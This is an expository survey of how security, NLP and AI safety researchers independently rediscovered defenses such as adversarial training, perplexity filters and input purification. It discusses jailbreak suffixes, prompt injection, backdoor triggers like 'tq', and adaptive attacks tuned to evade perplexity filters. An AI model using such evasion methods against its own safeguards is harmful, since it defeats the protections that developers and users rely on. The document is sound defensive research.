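# Independent rediscovery and separate vocabularies in machine learning security research

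## What counts as rediscovery, and who the three communities are

Three research communities look for ways to prevent machine learning models from failing, whether by accident or because someone makes them fail. They are computer security, natural language processing (NLP, the study of programs that handle human language) and AI safety. Each has its own conferences, habits and vocabulary, and the three have often proposed similar defenses under different names. A defense here means any method for stopping people from manipulating a model or stopping the model from behaving harmfully.

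One such defense is to search for inputs on which a trained model fails, add them to the training data with the right answers, train again, and repeat. Security researchers call this adversarial training, and NLP researchers often call it adversarial data augmentation. In AI safety, a similar loop is called red teaming. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a "red team" look for situations in which a model would fail disastrously, and that developers add each one to training until the team finds no more. A literature search under one of these names can easily miss work under the other two. The similarity alone is not enough to tell whether one group borrowed from another, found the method independently, or built something that only looks the same.

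### The three communities

Computer security researchers publish mainly at four annual conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Reviewers there expect a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. The defender plans for the worst case. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes security problems as min-max games, in which the attacker picks the input that does the most damage, the defender picks the model that minimizes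 that damage, and each side then responds to the other's latest move.

NLP researchers publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, such as ACL and EMNLP, whose papers go into a free online archive. Their threat models tend to be looser. A typical attacker may misspell words or swap them for synonyms, as long as a human reader would still understand the text the same way. Often researchers assume no attacker and alter inputs to find out what a model has really learned. Until 2024, the association barred authors from posting a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) from a month before the submission deadline until the decision, which slowed the spread of results to outsiders.

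AI safety has a different origin, which Lin and colleagues trace to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, that a future machine with general intelligence might harm humanity even if nobody attacked it. The typical threat is therefore an accident or a badly chosen goal, and some researchers treat the model itself as the adversary. Safety researchers publish a lot on forums, chiefly LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum, where readers comment within hours. They also release preprints and reports on company websites, and some of these never go to a journal or conference. Citation indexes cover forum posts poorly, so an idea can be common knowledge among safety researchers but almost invisible to someone searching conference proceedings.

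All three communities also publish at the general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), and many people belong to more than one. Still, Qi and colleagues found the split in funding as well as in research. A US National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such work under a separate program. Researchers also disagree on whether "AI security" is part of AI safety or the other way round.

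A dispute over chatbots illustrates how the outlooks differ. When researchers tricked a model into explaining how to build a bomb, critics answered that the instructions were too naive to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues explain that, from a security point of view, this was still a failure, because the system was supposed to refuse and an attacker made it comply. The security researchers were testing whether the safeguard held, not how much harm the instructions could do, partly because the same safeguard would later be used on more capable models.

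### Five terms for attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model handles it wrongly. Security researchers have an older term, evasion, from their work on spam filters and malware detectors. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is usually the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules.

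In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The victim is usually the user. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a rare phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. Attackers usually plant it during training, often by adding doctored examples to the data.

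An adaptive attack is a test attack whose designer knows the defense and builds the attack to defeat it. Security researchers give little credit to a defense that has survived only older attacks, because a real attacker would study the defense first.

### Multiple discovery

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) used the term "multiples" for similar discoveries by scientists who work independently of one another. Some are nearly simultaneous, while in others a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier. Merton argued that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He pointed out that this explanation was itself a multiple, since historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists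 had all arrived at it over the previous century and a half.

Merton had put the claim more sharply two years earlier, in a 1961 paper. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes its "apparently incorrigible hypothesis" that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton's paper used the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until others rediscovered them.

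Computer science also has well-known multiples. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a certain logic puzzle is as hard as any in a huge class of problems, and Leonid Levin found a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at the same time. Whitty also describes how Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland and two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, independently worked out which networks can be drawn on a page without crossing lines. Kuratowski presented the result as one about curves in topology, while the Americans presented it as one about graphs. The graph theorist Frank Harary, whom Whitty cites, thought independent discovery was probably the rule in a field growing as fast as graph theory, and machine learning has grown much faster.

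Merton thought this repetition could be useful, though he allowed that it may be wasteful on routine problems. He argued that nobody knows how many people must attack a hard problem before one of them solves it, so a funder who pays for a single team may get no solution. A published finding can also go unnoticed, "lost in the noise of the great information system" of science, as Merton put it, and then someone has to report it again.

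For a long time the evidence consisted of hand-made lists. Merton's had 264 cases, and the longest, by Dean Simonton, had 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test the idea on the citation records of more than 40 million journal articles. They scored each article with the disruption index,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later authors cite the new work and drop the old. The study then took 12,564 highly cited, high-scoring papers and counted how many had displaced the same predecessor, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both displaced Kurt Gödel. Merton had modeled multiples with a Poisson distribution, which is what one gets if discoveries arrive independently at a steady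 average rate, and in which very large clusters are vanishingly rare. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead: a few ideas had many discoverers. They take this as support for Merton's main claim and as evidence against the mathematics.

This may be weak evidence about machine learning, because the data leave out conference papers, where most computer science appears. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also points out that a single missing citation can change the index drastically. If an article has one reference and everybody who cites either work cites both, D is −1. If the article had left that reference out, D would be 1. Missing citations are to be expected between communities that do not read each other, so someone still has to read the papers to judge individual cases.

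### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for treating two things as the same because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for treating two things as different because their names differ. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* credits the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927, whose example was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement". A more recent example of the jangle fallacy may be "grit", which may be little more than conscientiousness under another name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jingle fallacy with two questionnaires meant to measure "orderliness", one with the item "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything".

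Adversarial training and adversarial data augmentation may be an example of jangle, where one concept goes by two names. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, whom Merton quotes, accused colleagues of using "new terms for old concepts to give them a look of originality", though he thought deliberate plagiarists were a small minority.

Jingle is also common. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes fairness papers for using "disparate impact", the name of a complex legal doctrine, for a simple equation. Lin and colleagues similarly use "prompt injection" for attacks that force a language model past its safety filters, which are jailbreaks in the sense defined above. The distinction matters in practice because a defense that stops a model from obeying text on a web page does not protect against a user who types the forbidden request directly.

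According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists focus mostly on jangle because standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily. As a result, researchers sometimes dismiss a real distinction as a needless new label. Anyone who looks for rediscoveries risks making the same mistake.

### A test for each case

Three questions guard against both errors. The first is whether the operation is the same, which can be answered by setting aside the method's name and writing down what it takes in, what it computes, and whether it acts during training or afterwards. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of repeated discoveries in the mathematics of random processes, sets a precedent. It counts a rediscovery only when people found the same thing in the same way, so two models that reach a similar result by different mathematics count as separate discoveries. Even under this strict rule, almost everything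 in the survey had been discovered at least twice. The branching process, a model of how family lines or chain reactions spread and die out, was discovered once and rediscovered six times in about a century.

Are the threat and the guarantee the same? The threat covers who the attacker is, if there is one, and what that attacker can do. The guarantee may be a mathematical proof, a success rate against particular attacks, or good behavior on average. Lin and colleagues give an example from ordinary messaging in which two methods have almost identical steps but only one protects against an attacker. Alice sends Bob a message with a short code computed from its contents, and Bob recomputes the code to check that it matches. If the code is a plain checksum, it catches random noise on the line, but an eavesdropper who changes the message can compute a new checksum. If the code also depends on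 a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold, the eavesdropper cannot forge it.

Whether a result counts as a rediscovery depends partly on whether the later authors knew of the earlier work. Signs that they did include a citation in their paper or in another by the same group, a shared author, or an acknowledgment.

A case is an independent rediscovery if the operation, threat and guarantee all match and the later group did not know of the earlier work. It is an acknowledged transfer if the group took the method from another field and cited the source. It is a partial overlap if the operation matches but the threat or the guarantee does not. Sometimes two labels fit, since authors may cite their source and then use the method against a new threat, which is both an acknowledged transfer and a partial overlap.

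Knowledge is the hardest of these to establish, because a missing citation does not prove ignorance. People forget what they have read. Merton tells of W. Allen Wallis, co-author of a 1956 statistics textbook that numbered its tables by the page they appeared on. An economist pointed out that a 1932 handbook had already done this. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his own office, that he could not remember opening it, and that he might well have seen the system, forgotten it, and then thought of it again. This is called cryptomnesia, and it can also happen with one's own work. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea behind a famous experiment on nerve signals. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had published the idea eighteen years before that night.

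Authors also leave out work they know. Some ideas circulate for years as common knowledge with no obvious paper to cite, and a conference author may not consider a forum post citable. Priority disputes can leave a record of who knew what, but they have become less common. In Merton's sample, 92% of the multiple discoveries from before 1700 led to a dispute, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century.

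A citation can also make independent work look borrowed. Freud published an explanation of déjà vu in 1907 without knowing that Grasset had offered much the same one in 1904. He acknowledged this in a 1913 paper that cited Grasset, but someone using only citation data would see the citation and might conclude that Freud had borrowed the idea. The same thing can happen in peer review, when a referee points out an earlier paper and the authors add it to their reference list after finishing the work.

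## Training on worst-case inputs, from spam filters to language models

Adversarial training goes back at least to email spam filtering. Spam filters of the early 2000s learned from examples which words were typical of spam. Spammers got past them by adding harmless words or breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and the filters' owners then had to rebuild them by hand.

### The spam game

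Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to automate the rebuilding by modeling it as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was naive Bayes, the usual choice at the time, which scores each word by the logarithm of how many times as likely it is to appear in spam as in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer knows every score, but each change to the message reduces the spammer's payoff, so the spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss. If that loss is greater than the gain from getting the message through, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

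The improved filter works backwards from the message it receives. Call that message x′. The filter replaces the ordinary probability that a piece of spam reads like x′ with

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would have left it alone. A message that looks like a typical disguise therefore becomes suspicious.

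Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 emails, 481 of them spam. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164. The researchers also ran the contest over repeated rounds, training a new naive Bayes model on the disguised mail in each one. It never settled, because words the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became signs of legitimate mail again.

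A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek cited Dalvi and colleagues and corrected them, objecting that real spammers rarely know a filter's exact scores. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had a broader worry. A classifier may lean heavily on one feature that later disappears, because a camera pixel dies or because a word goes out of fashion among spammers. They trained a classifier on the assumption that an opponent would delete the K most useful features from every example. For an example x with label y (+1 or −1) and a classifier with weights w, the ordinary loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x). The worst-case loss is

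max(0, 1 − y w·x + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼxⱼ, the contributions of individual features to the right answer. Training minimizes the total of these losses plus a penalty on large weights, which standard optimization software can do. On handwritten digits, the 50 worst deletions made a five look much like a three. When the researchers deleted pixels at random from the test images, the new classifier's error rose more slowly than that of an ordinary one.

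Globerson and Roweis also described spam filtering as a two-player game, but they cited neither of the earlier spam papers. They credited work on robust optimization, the mathematics of making good decisions with uncertain data. They may well have thought of the game independently, but the overlap is partial, because their method differs from that of Dalvi and colleagues and also covers broken sensors.

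### Following the gradient

These early studies focused on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field by Biggio and Roli, describes how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as hard as they could. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got through.

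Šrndić and Laskov then joined the team that showed why this was misleading. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that they had presented in 2013 and later put online, used the classifier's own gradient, which gives the direction in which its output changes fastest. If g(x) is the score for "malicious" and x⁰ is the original file, the attacker wants to

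minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers g. If the step breaks the limit, it moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. Then it repeats until the score stops falling.

In the PDF experiment, the classifier counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to fool a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much safer because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the attack algorithm had little gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded resemblance to legitimate files, the attack worked on neural networks too. It also worked when the attacker had only a substitute classifier trained on 100 files.

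Biggio and colleagues cited all three spam-era papers, so the line of descent within security is clear. They had less to offer on defense, though one clause in their conclusion suggests adding the attack samples to the training set.

### Deep networks and the min-max objective

At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, and their account did not involve an attacker. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network classify x + r as l. They could always find one, and it was usually too small for a person to notice.

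They also trained a small digit-recognition network on a mix of ordinary data and adversarial examples, continually replacing part of the adversarial pool. Its error on normal test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a common method of preventing overfitting and about 1.3% for a newer one. This improvement came only when they also altered the outputs of the network's hidden layers, and altering the higher layers seemed to help most. The paper compares the procedure to hard-negative mining, in which computer vision researchers retrain a model on examples it gets wrong. None of the paper's 13 references is to security research.

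Finding each example this way was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the training loss, θ the network's parameters, and ε the most that any pixel may change. The formula moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The researchers trained the network to minimize the average of its loss on normal images and its loss on altered ones. The error on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error between 86% and 91%, so choosing the worst-case direction mattered. This paper cites no security research either.

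Aleksander Madry's group put the idea in its now standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over examples, each an input x with its correct label y. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one such change, and L is the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted change that raises the loss most on each example. The outer minimization searches for parameters that keep the average loss low despite these changes.

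A toy model with two weights, w = (2, −1), can illustrate one training step. The model answers "yes" when the score w·x is positive. For the example x = (0.5, 0.2), the correct answer is "yes", and S contains all changes of up to 0.3 to each number in x.

1. The original score is 0.8, so the model is right.
2. The inner search moves both numbers in the direction that lowers the score. The result is x′ = (0.2, 0.5), with a score of −0.1, and the model is now wrong. The usual loss for such a model, ln(1 + e^(−score)), has risen from 0.37 to 0.74.
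3. The outer step changes the weights to reduce the loss at x′. With a step size of 1, they become about (2.11, −0.74).
4. The score is now 0.05 for x′ and 0.9 for x, so the model gets both right. The next step starts with a new search, since the worst input may have moved.

No simple formula gives the worst input for a deep network, so the inner search takes many small gradient steps and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. This method is called projected gradient descent, and it is essentially the procedure that Biggio and colleagues had used on PDF files.

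The objective was also older than deep learning. If S is the set of ways to delete K features and L is the loss that Globerson and Roweis used, the formula becomes theirs, apart from the penalty on large weights. The two are similar because both draw on robust optimization. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) acknowledges this source and traces such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work came before robust optimization.

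Adversarial training covers only changes in the allowed set S. Because its search for the worst change is approximate, a low training loss does not prove that S contains no damaging change. Methods such as randomized smoothing can provide such a proof.

### Did the field begin in 2014?

Many later papers date the study of adversarial examples to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this the "primary misconception" about the field. Their timeline begins with the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. Marco Barreno and colleagues published a classification of attacks on machine learning in 2006, and a major machine learning conference held a workshop on the subject in 2007. The timeline puts work on deep networks in a separate column, with dashed lines to the earlier findings it resembles.

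The projected gradient attack is the most convincing rediscovery in the timeline. Biggio and colleagues published it in 2013, and Alexey Kurakin and colleagues used a similar attack on deep networks in 2016. By then researchers on deep networks were also considering attackers, so both the operation and the threat match. Neither version is guaranteed to find the worst input. The claim that the later group did not know of the earlier paper rests on Biggio and Roli's judgment. If they are right, the later group independently rediscovered what became the inner half of adversarial training. Biggio and Roli also say that researchers independently rediscovered attacks through a substitute model, which were used in 2017 to break a defense for deep networks.

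Biggio co-wrote the earlier work, so he has a stake in the matter. But Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 and 2014 papers on deep networks, gave feedback on the timeline. According to Biggio and Roli, Goodfellow also explained in a talk that the two groups started from different premises. The reference lists of the two papers are consistent with that account.

Biggio and Roli's case is weaker for the defense. They describe the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues as the product of repeated retraining on simulated attacks, much like adversarial training. That description fits the experiment in which filter and spammer took turns, but the main algorithm recalculates probabilities and never trains on an altered message. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to improve accuracy and had no attacker in mind. They probably did not know of the earlier group, but the two defenses overlap only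 partly.

The history also takes on misconceptions about how to test a model:

- **Adversarial examples should be as small as possible.** Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change because they were measuring how sensitive a network was. An attacker who may change more will do so, to make the model confidently wrong. Several defenses withstood minimal changes and then failed against stronger attacks. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack.
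- **Surviving a weak attack shows that a model is secure.** This was the mistake with the nonlinear PDF detector, whose designers had used an attack better suited to linear classifiers.
- **Some attackers know nothing about their target.** Even an attacker who can only send queries usually knows what the system is for and roughly what data it uses. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes pixels.

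There are good reasons to think deep networks still raised a new problem. A spammer's changes are visible to anyone who reads the message, but Szegedy and colleagues fooled some of the best vision models of the day with imperceptible changes to images. This contradicted the common assumption that such models treat nearly identical images alike. Changes that fooled one network could also fool another. When the researchers trained two networks on separate halves of a dataset and enlarged the changes that fooled one, the other misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Biggio and Roli concede part of this point, noting that two nearly identical images can end up far apart in a deep network's internal representation, so retraining only the last layers does not solve the problem.

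However, the data in the same 2013 paper are evidence against a sharp break. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, needed to make a model misclassify every training image. It was 0.062 for a simple linear classifier and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models are vulnerable because they are too linear. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the worst direction, and the average size of a weight is m, the output shifts by εmn, so tiny changes to hundreds of pixels add up to a large change in the output.

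The vulnerability is therefore older than deep learning, though the discovery that perturbations too small to see could fool image recognition was new. Deep networks may also have made the defense more useful. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network with a hidden layer at least has the capacity to learn to resist such perturbations, which a shallow linear model lacks.

### From pixels to words and activations

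An attacker can change an image slightly by adjusting its pixel values, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, instead altered word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) uses the same method and credits both Goodfellow and Miyato. The method approximates the loss near the embeddings by a straight line and takes a step of limited size in the direction that raises the loss. A variant, virtual adversarial training, looks for the change that most alters the model's output and penalizes that alteration, so it can use unlabeled text. FreeLB, a 2019 method for larger language models, takes several gradient steps instead of one.

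Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, so the move into NLP was plainly a transfer. It was also a partial overlap, because Miyato and colleagues had a new purpose, to improve accuracy and reduce overfitting. An altered embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so an attacker could not type it.

NLP researchers also augment training data with copies of its sentences that have typos, synonyms, or missing words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this method alongside adversarial training and virtual adversarial training. Such augmentation is adversarial training only if someone searches for the most damaging edits. Random edits are closer to the random noise that Goodfellow and colleagues found helped very little. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had already modeled a spammer who picked the most useful synonyms.

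Safety researchers have moved the perturbation deeper into the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a language model as two functions. The first, f, turns text into activations, the numbers that the network computes in its intermediate layers. The second, g, turns activations into output. The attack adds a change δ of limited size to the activations, and training minimizes

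Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

In the targeted version, each prompt x comes with a harmless answer y and a harmful one. The inner step searches for the change δ to the activations that pushes the model toward the harmful answer, and the outer step trains the model to give the harmless one anyway. Users cannot edit activations directly, but this method lets developers train against a harmful behavior without first finding the text that would trigger it.

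In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had found altering hidden layers more useful than altering the input. Goodfellow and colleagues usually found the opposite, because the activations in many of their networks grew so large that the perturbation hardly mattered. The 2024 paper adds the threat, a harmful behavior that survives ordinary safety training. It cites a source for projected gradient descent, so it acknowledges that its search method is borrowed, and it overlaps only partly with the 2013 experiment.

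| Work | What changes | How the search works | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Words in an email | Cheapest successful disguise | Spammer |
| Globerson and Roweis | Features, by deletion | K most harmful deletions | Spammer or broken sensor |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Pixels and hidden layers | Smallest change that alters the answer | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Mainly pixels | One gradient step | None in particular |
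| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | Pixels | Many gradient steps within a limit | Attacker |
| Miyato and colleagues | Word embeddings | One gradient step | None |
| *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* | Activations | Many gradient steps within a limit | Harmful behavior with unknown triggers |

More recent work uses the NLP method to defend language models against jailbreaks. Searching for jailbreaks word by word during training takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often search among embeddings instead and call this continuous adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues did much the same with a smaller network in 2016, but they were not defending against an attacker, so this overlap is also partial.

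In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) train the model against the worst permitted mix of examples as well as the worst change to each example. Their method shifts weight toward the examples on which the attack does the most damage, with a fixed limit on how far the weights may move from the equal weights of ordinary training.

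Jailbreaks consist of real text, so it is not obvious why training on altered embeddings should help against them. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied a simplified model, a linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper bound on its error under attack, which falls as the perturbations allowed in embedding space during training grow. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore propose adding a term based on these values to the training objective for full-size language models, although their proof does not cover such models.

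## Filtering improbable text and rewriting suspicious inputs

Checking a model's inputs often takes fewer resources than changing the model itself through adversarial training. A filter can reject inputs that look wrong, or a second model can reword them in the hope of disrupting the attack. These defenses can stop many attacks on language models because the attacks contain strings that no person would write.

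### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity turns the probabilities of the tokens in a text into a single number. For a text of t tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Predictable text has a low perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their negative logarithms average 1.73, so the perplexity is about 5.6, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing each token from 5.6 equally likely options. If an attacker adds two tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each and the other probabilities stay the same, the average rises to 4.22 and the perplexity to about 68.

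### ONION

In *ONION* (2020), Qi, Chen and colleagues used perplexity to protect text classifiers against backdoors. Attackers at the time mostly used a meaningless word such as "cf", or a fixed sentence, as the trigger. Either one makes the surrounding text less fluent. ONION deletes each word of an input in turn and measures the perplexity of what is left with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The suspicion score of word i is

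fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without that word. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold on ordinary text, as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

In the sentence "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", the trigger "tq" scored 211 and the surname "Jagger" scored 86. ONION removed both, and the sentence still reads as praise. Mistakenly removing ordinary words did little harm. In one experiment on film reviews, the attack always worked when the trigger stayed in and worked 18% of the time when ONION removed it, regardless of how many ordinary words ONION also removed.

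Across three datasets and five kinds of attack, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary text by about one. On film reviews, with BERT (a language model from Google) as the classifier, it lowered the success rate of a rare-word trigger by 60 points but that of an inserted sentence by only 24. Deleting one word at a time probably does little to expose a fluent sentence.

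Qi and colleagues warned that stealthier triggers would get past ONION, and some already existed, such as the use of a particular sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) explains that ONION does poorly against these triggers because the change in perplexity no longer reveals them. ONION is also slow because it has to run GPT-2 again for every word it deletes. It took an average of 1.5 seconds per text in the tests reported in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023).

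NLP researchers soon adapted the method. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the change in perplexity to flag an entire input as poisoned, without trying to repair it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, used the method against a different threat. They had found phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay" that made classifiers fail even though nobody had planted a backdoor. The phrases worked because the underlying language model had been trained on badly cleaned web pages.

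Xu and colleagues' filter deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all. It cut the success rate of these phrases from 26–63% to 8–20%, while accuracy fell by 5 points on hate speech and 2.5 on film reviews. It was much less effective against backdoor triggers, which still worked about 80% of the time or more. Xu and colleagues credited ONION, which two of them had worked on.

### The jailbreak filters of 2023

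In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated jailbreak. Their program searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker adds to a forbidden request to make a chatbot answer it. Suffixes found on open models often worked on commercial chatbots too. Most of the suffixes were gibberish, and within months two groups had tried to detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

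Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used Zou's program to make 1,407 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, but so did some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected, and a few of these scored ten times as high as the attacks. Very short messages, computer code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English could all raise perplexity.

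Suffix attacks are long because the suffix is added to a complete request, while many odd-looking ordinary prompts are short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which look like normal prose.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity threshold on five small open chat models. They set it at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard collection of harmful requests, without suffixes. A plainly worded request for a bomb recipe therefore passes the filter, and blocking it depends on the model's safety training. A second version of the filter checks ten tokens at a time and rejects the prompt if the perplexity of any window is too high.

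Both versions stopped practically every suffix attack, including those on the Guanaco model, where 96% had worked before. But the plain filter also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected an average of 9%, rising to 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought that losing one harmless request in ten would be untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses or treating them as a hint that the user is malicious.

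They also tried adaptive attacks, in which the search for a suffix minimizes

(1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl,

where L_target is low when the jailbreak works, L_ppl is low when the text is fluent, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1 almost every suffix got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. With more weight on fluency, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, since 32% then passed the windowed filter and the attack itself worked more often.

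Neither of these papers cites ONION. The only earlier use of perplexity that Alon and Kamfonas mention was in an attack by Wenjuan Han and colleagues, who minimized it in 2020 to make adversarial examples read fluently. Han's group presented this work at EMNLP, which accepted ONION a year later. Jain and colleagues cite much NLP research on attacks, including the trigger search that Xu's group had modeled its own on.

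The 2023 filters overlap only partly with ONION. All of them use a language model to spot text that does not belong, and ONION and Alon and Kamfonas use the same model. But ONION compares a text with and without each word and then repairs it, while the later filters score a prompt as it stands and reject it. ONION's attacker has tampered with the model during training, whereas Zou's has only searched for its weak points. The 2022 papers are closer to the 2023 filters. Xu's group dealt with phrases found by automated search, and *Expose Backdoors on the Way* flagged whole inputs, but neither did both. It is unclear whether the 2023 groups knew of any of this work, though the idea is simple enough to occur to anyone who sees the garbled text.

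The two 2023 papers are better evidence of independent rediscovery, or more precisely of a nearly simultaneous case of what Merton called multiple discovery. Both respond to the same attack with the same operation, and neither offers a guarantee. Jain and colleagues do not cite Alon and Kamfonas, who first posted their paper in August. Alon and Kamfonas describe Jain's filter as recent work in a November revision, so they probably added the citation later and did not borrow the idea.

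### From purified images to paraphrased prompts

The history of rewriting is better documented. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen presented MagNet at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2017. It passes an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network is trained only on normal images, so the rebuilt image tends to lose the attacker's perturbation. Defense-GAN, published in 2018, replaces the image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Later methods add random noise to drown out the perturbation, then remove the noise over many steps with a generative model. This family of defenses is called adversarial purification.

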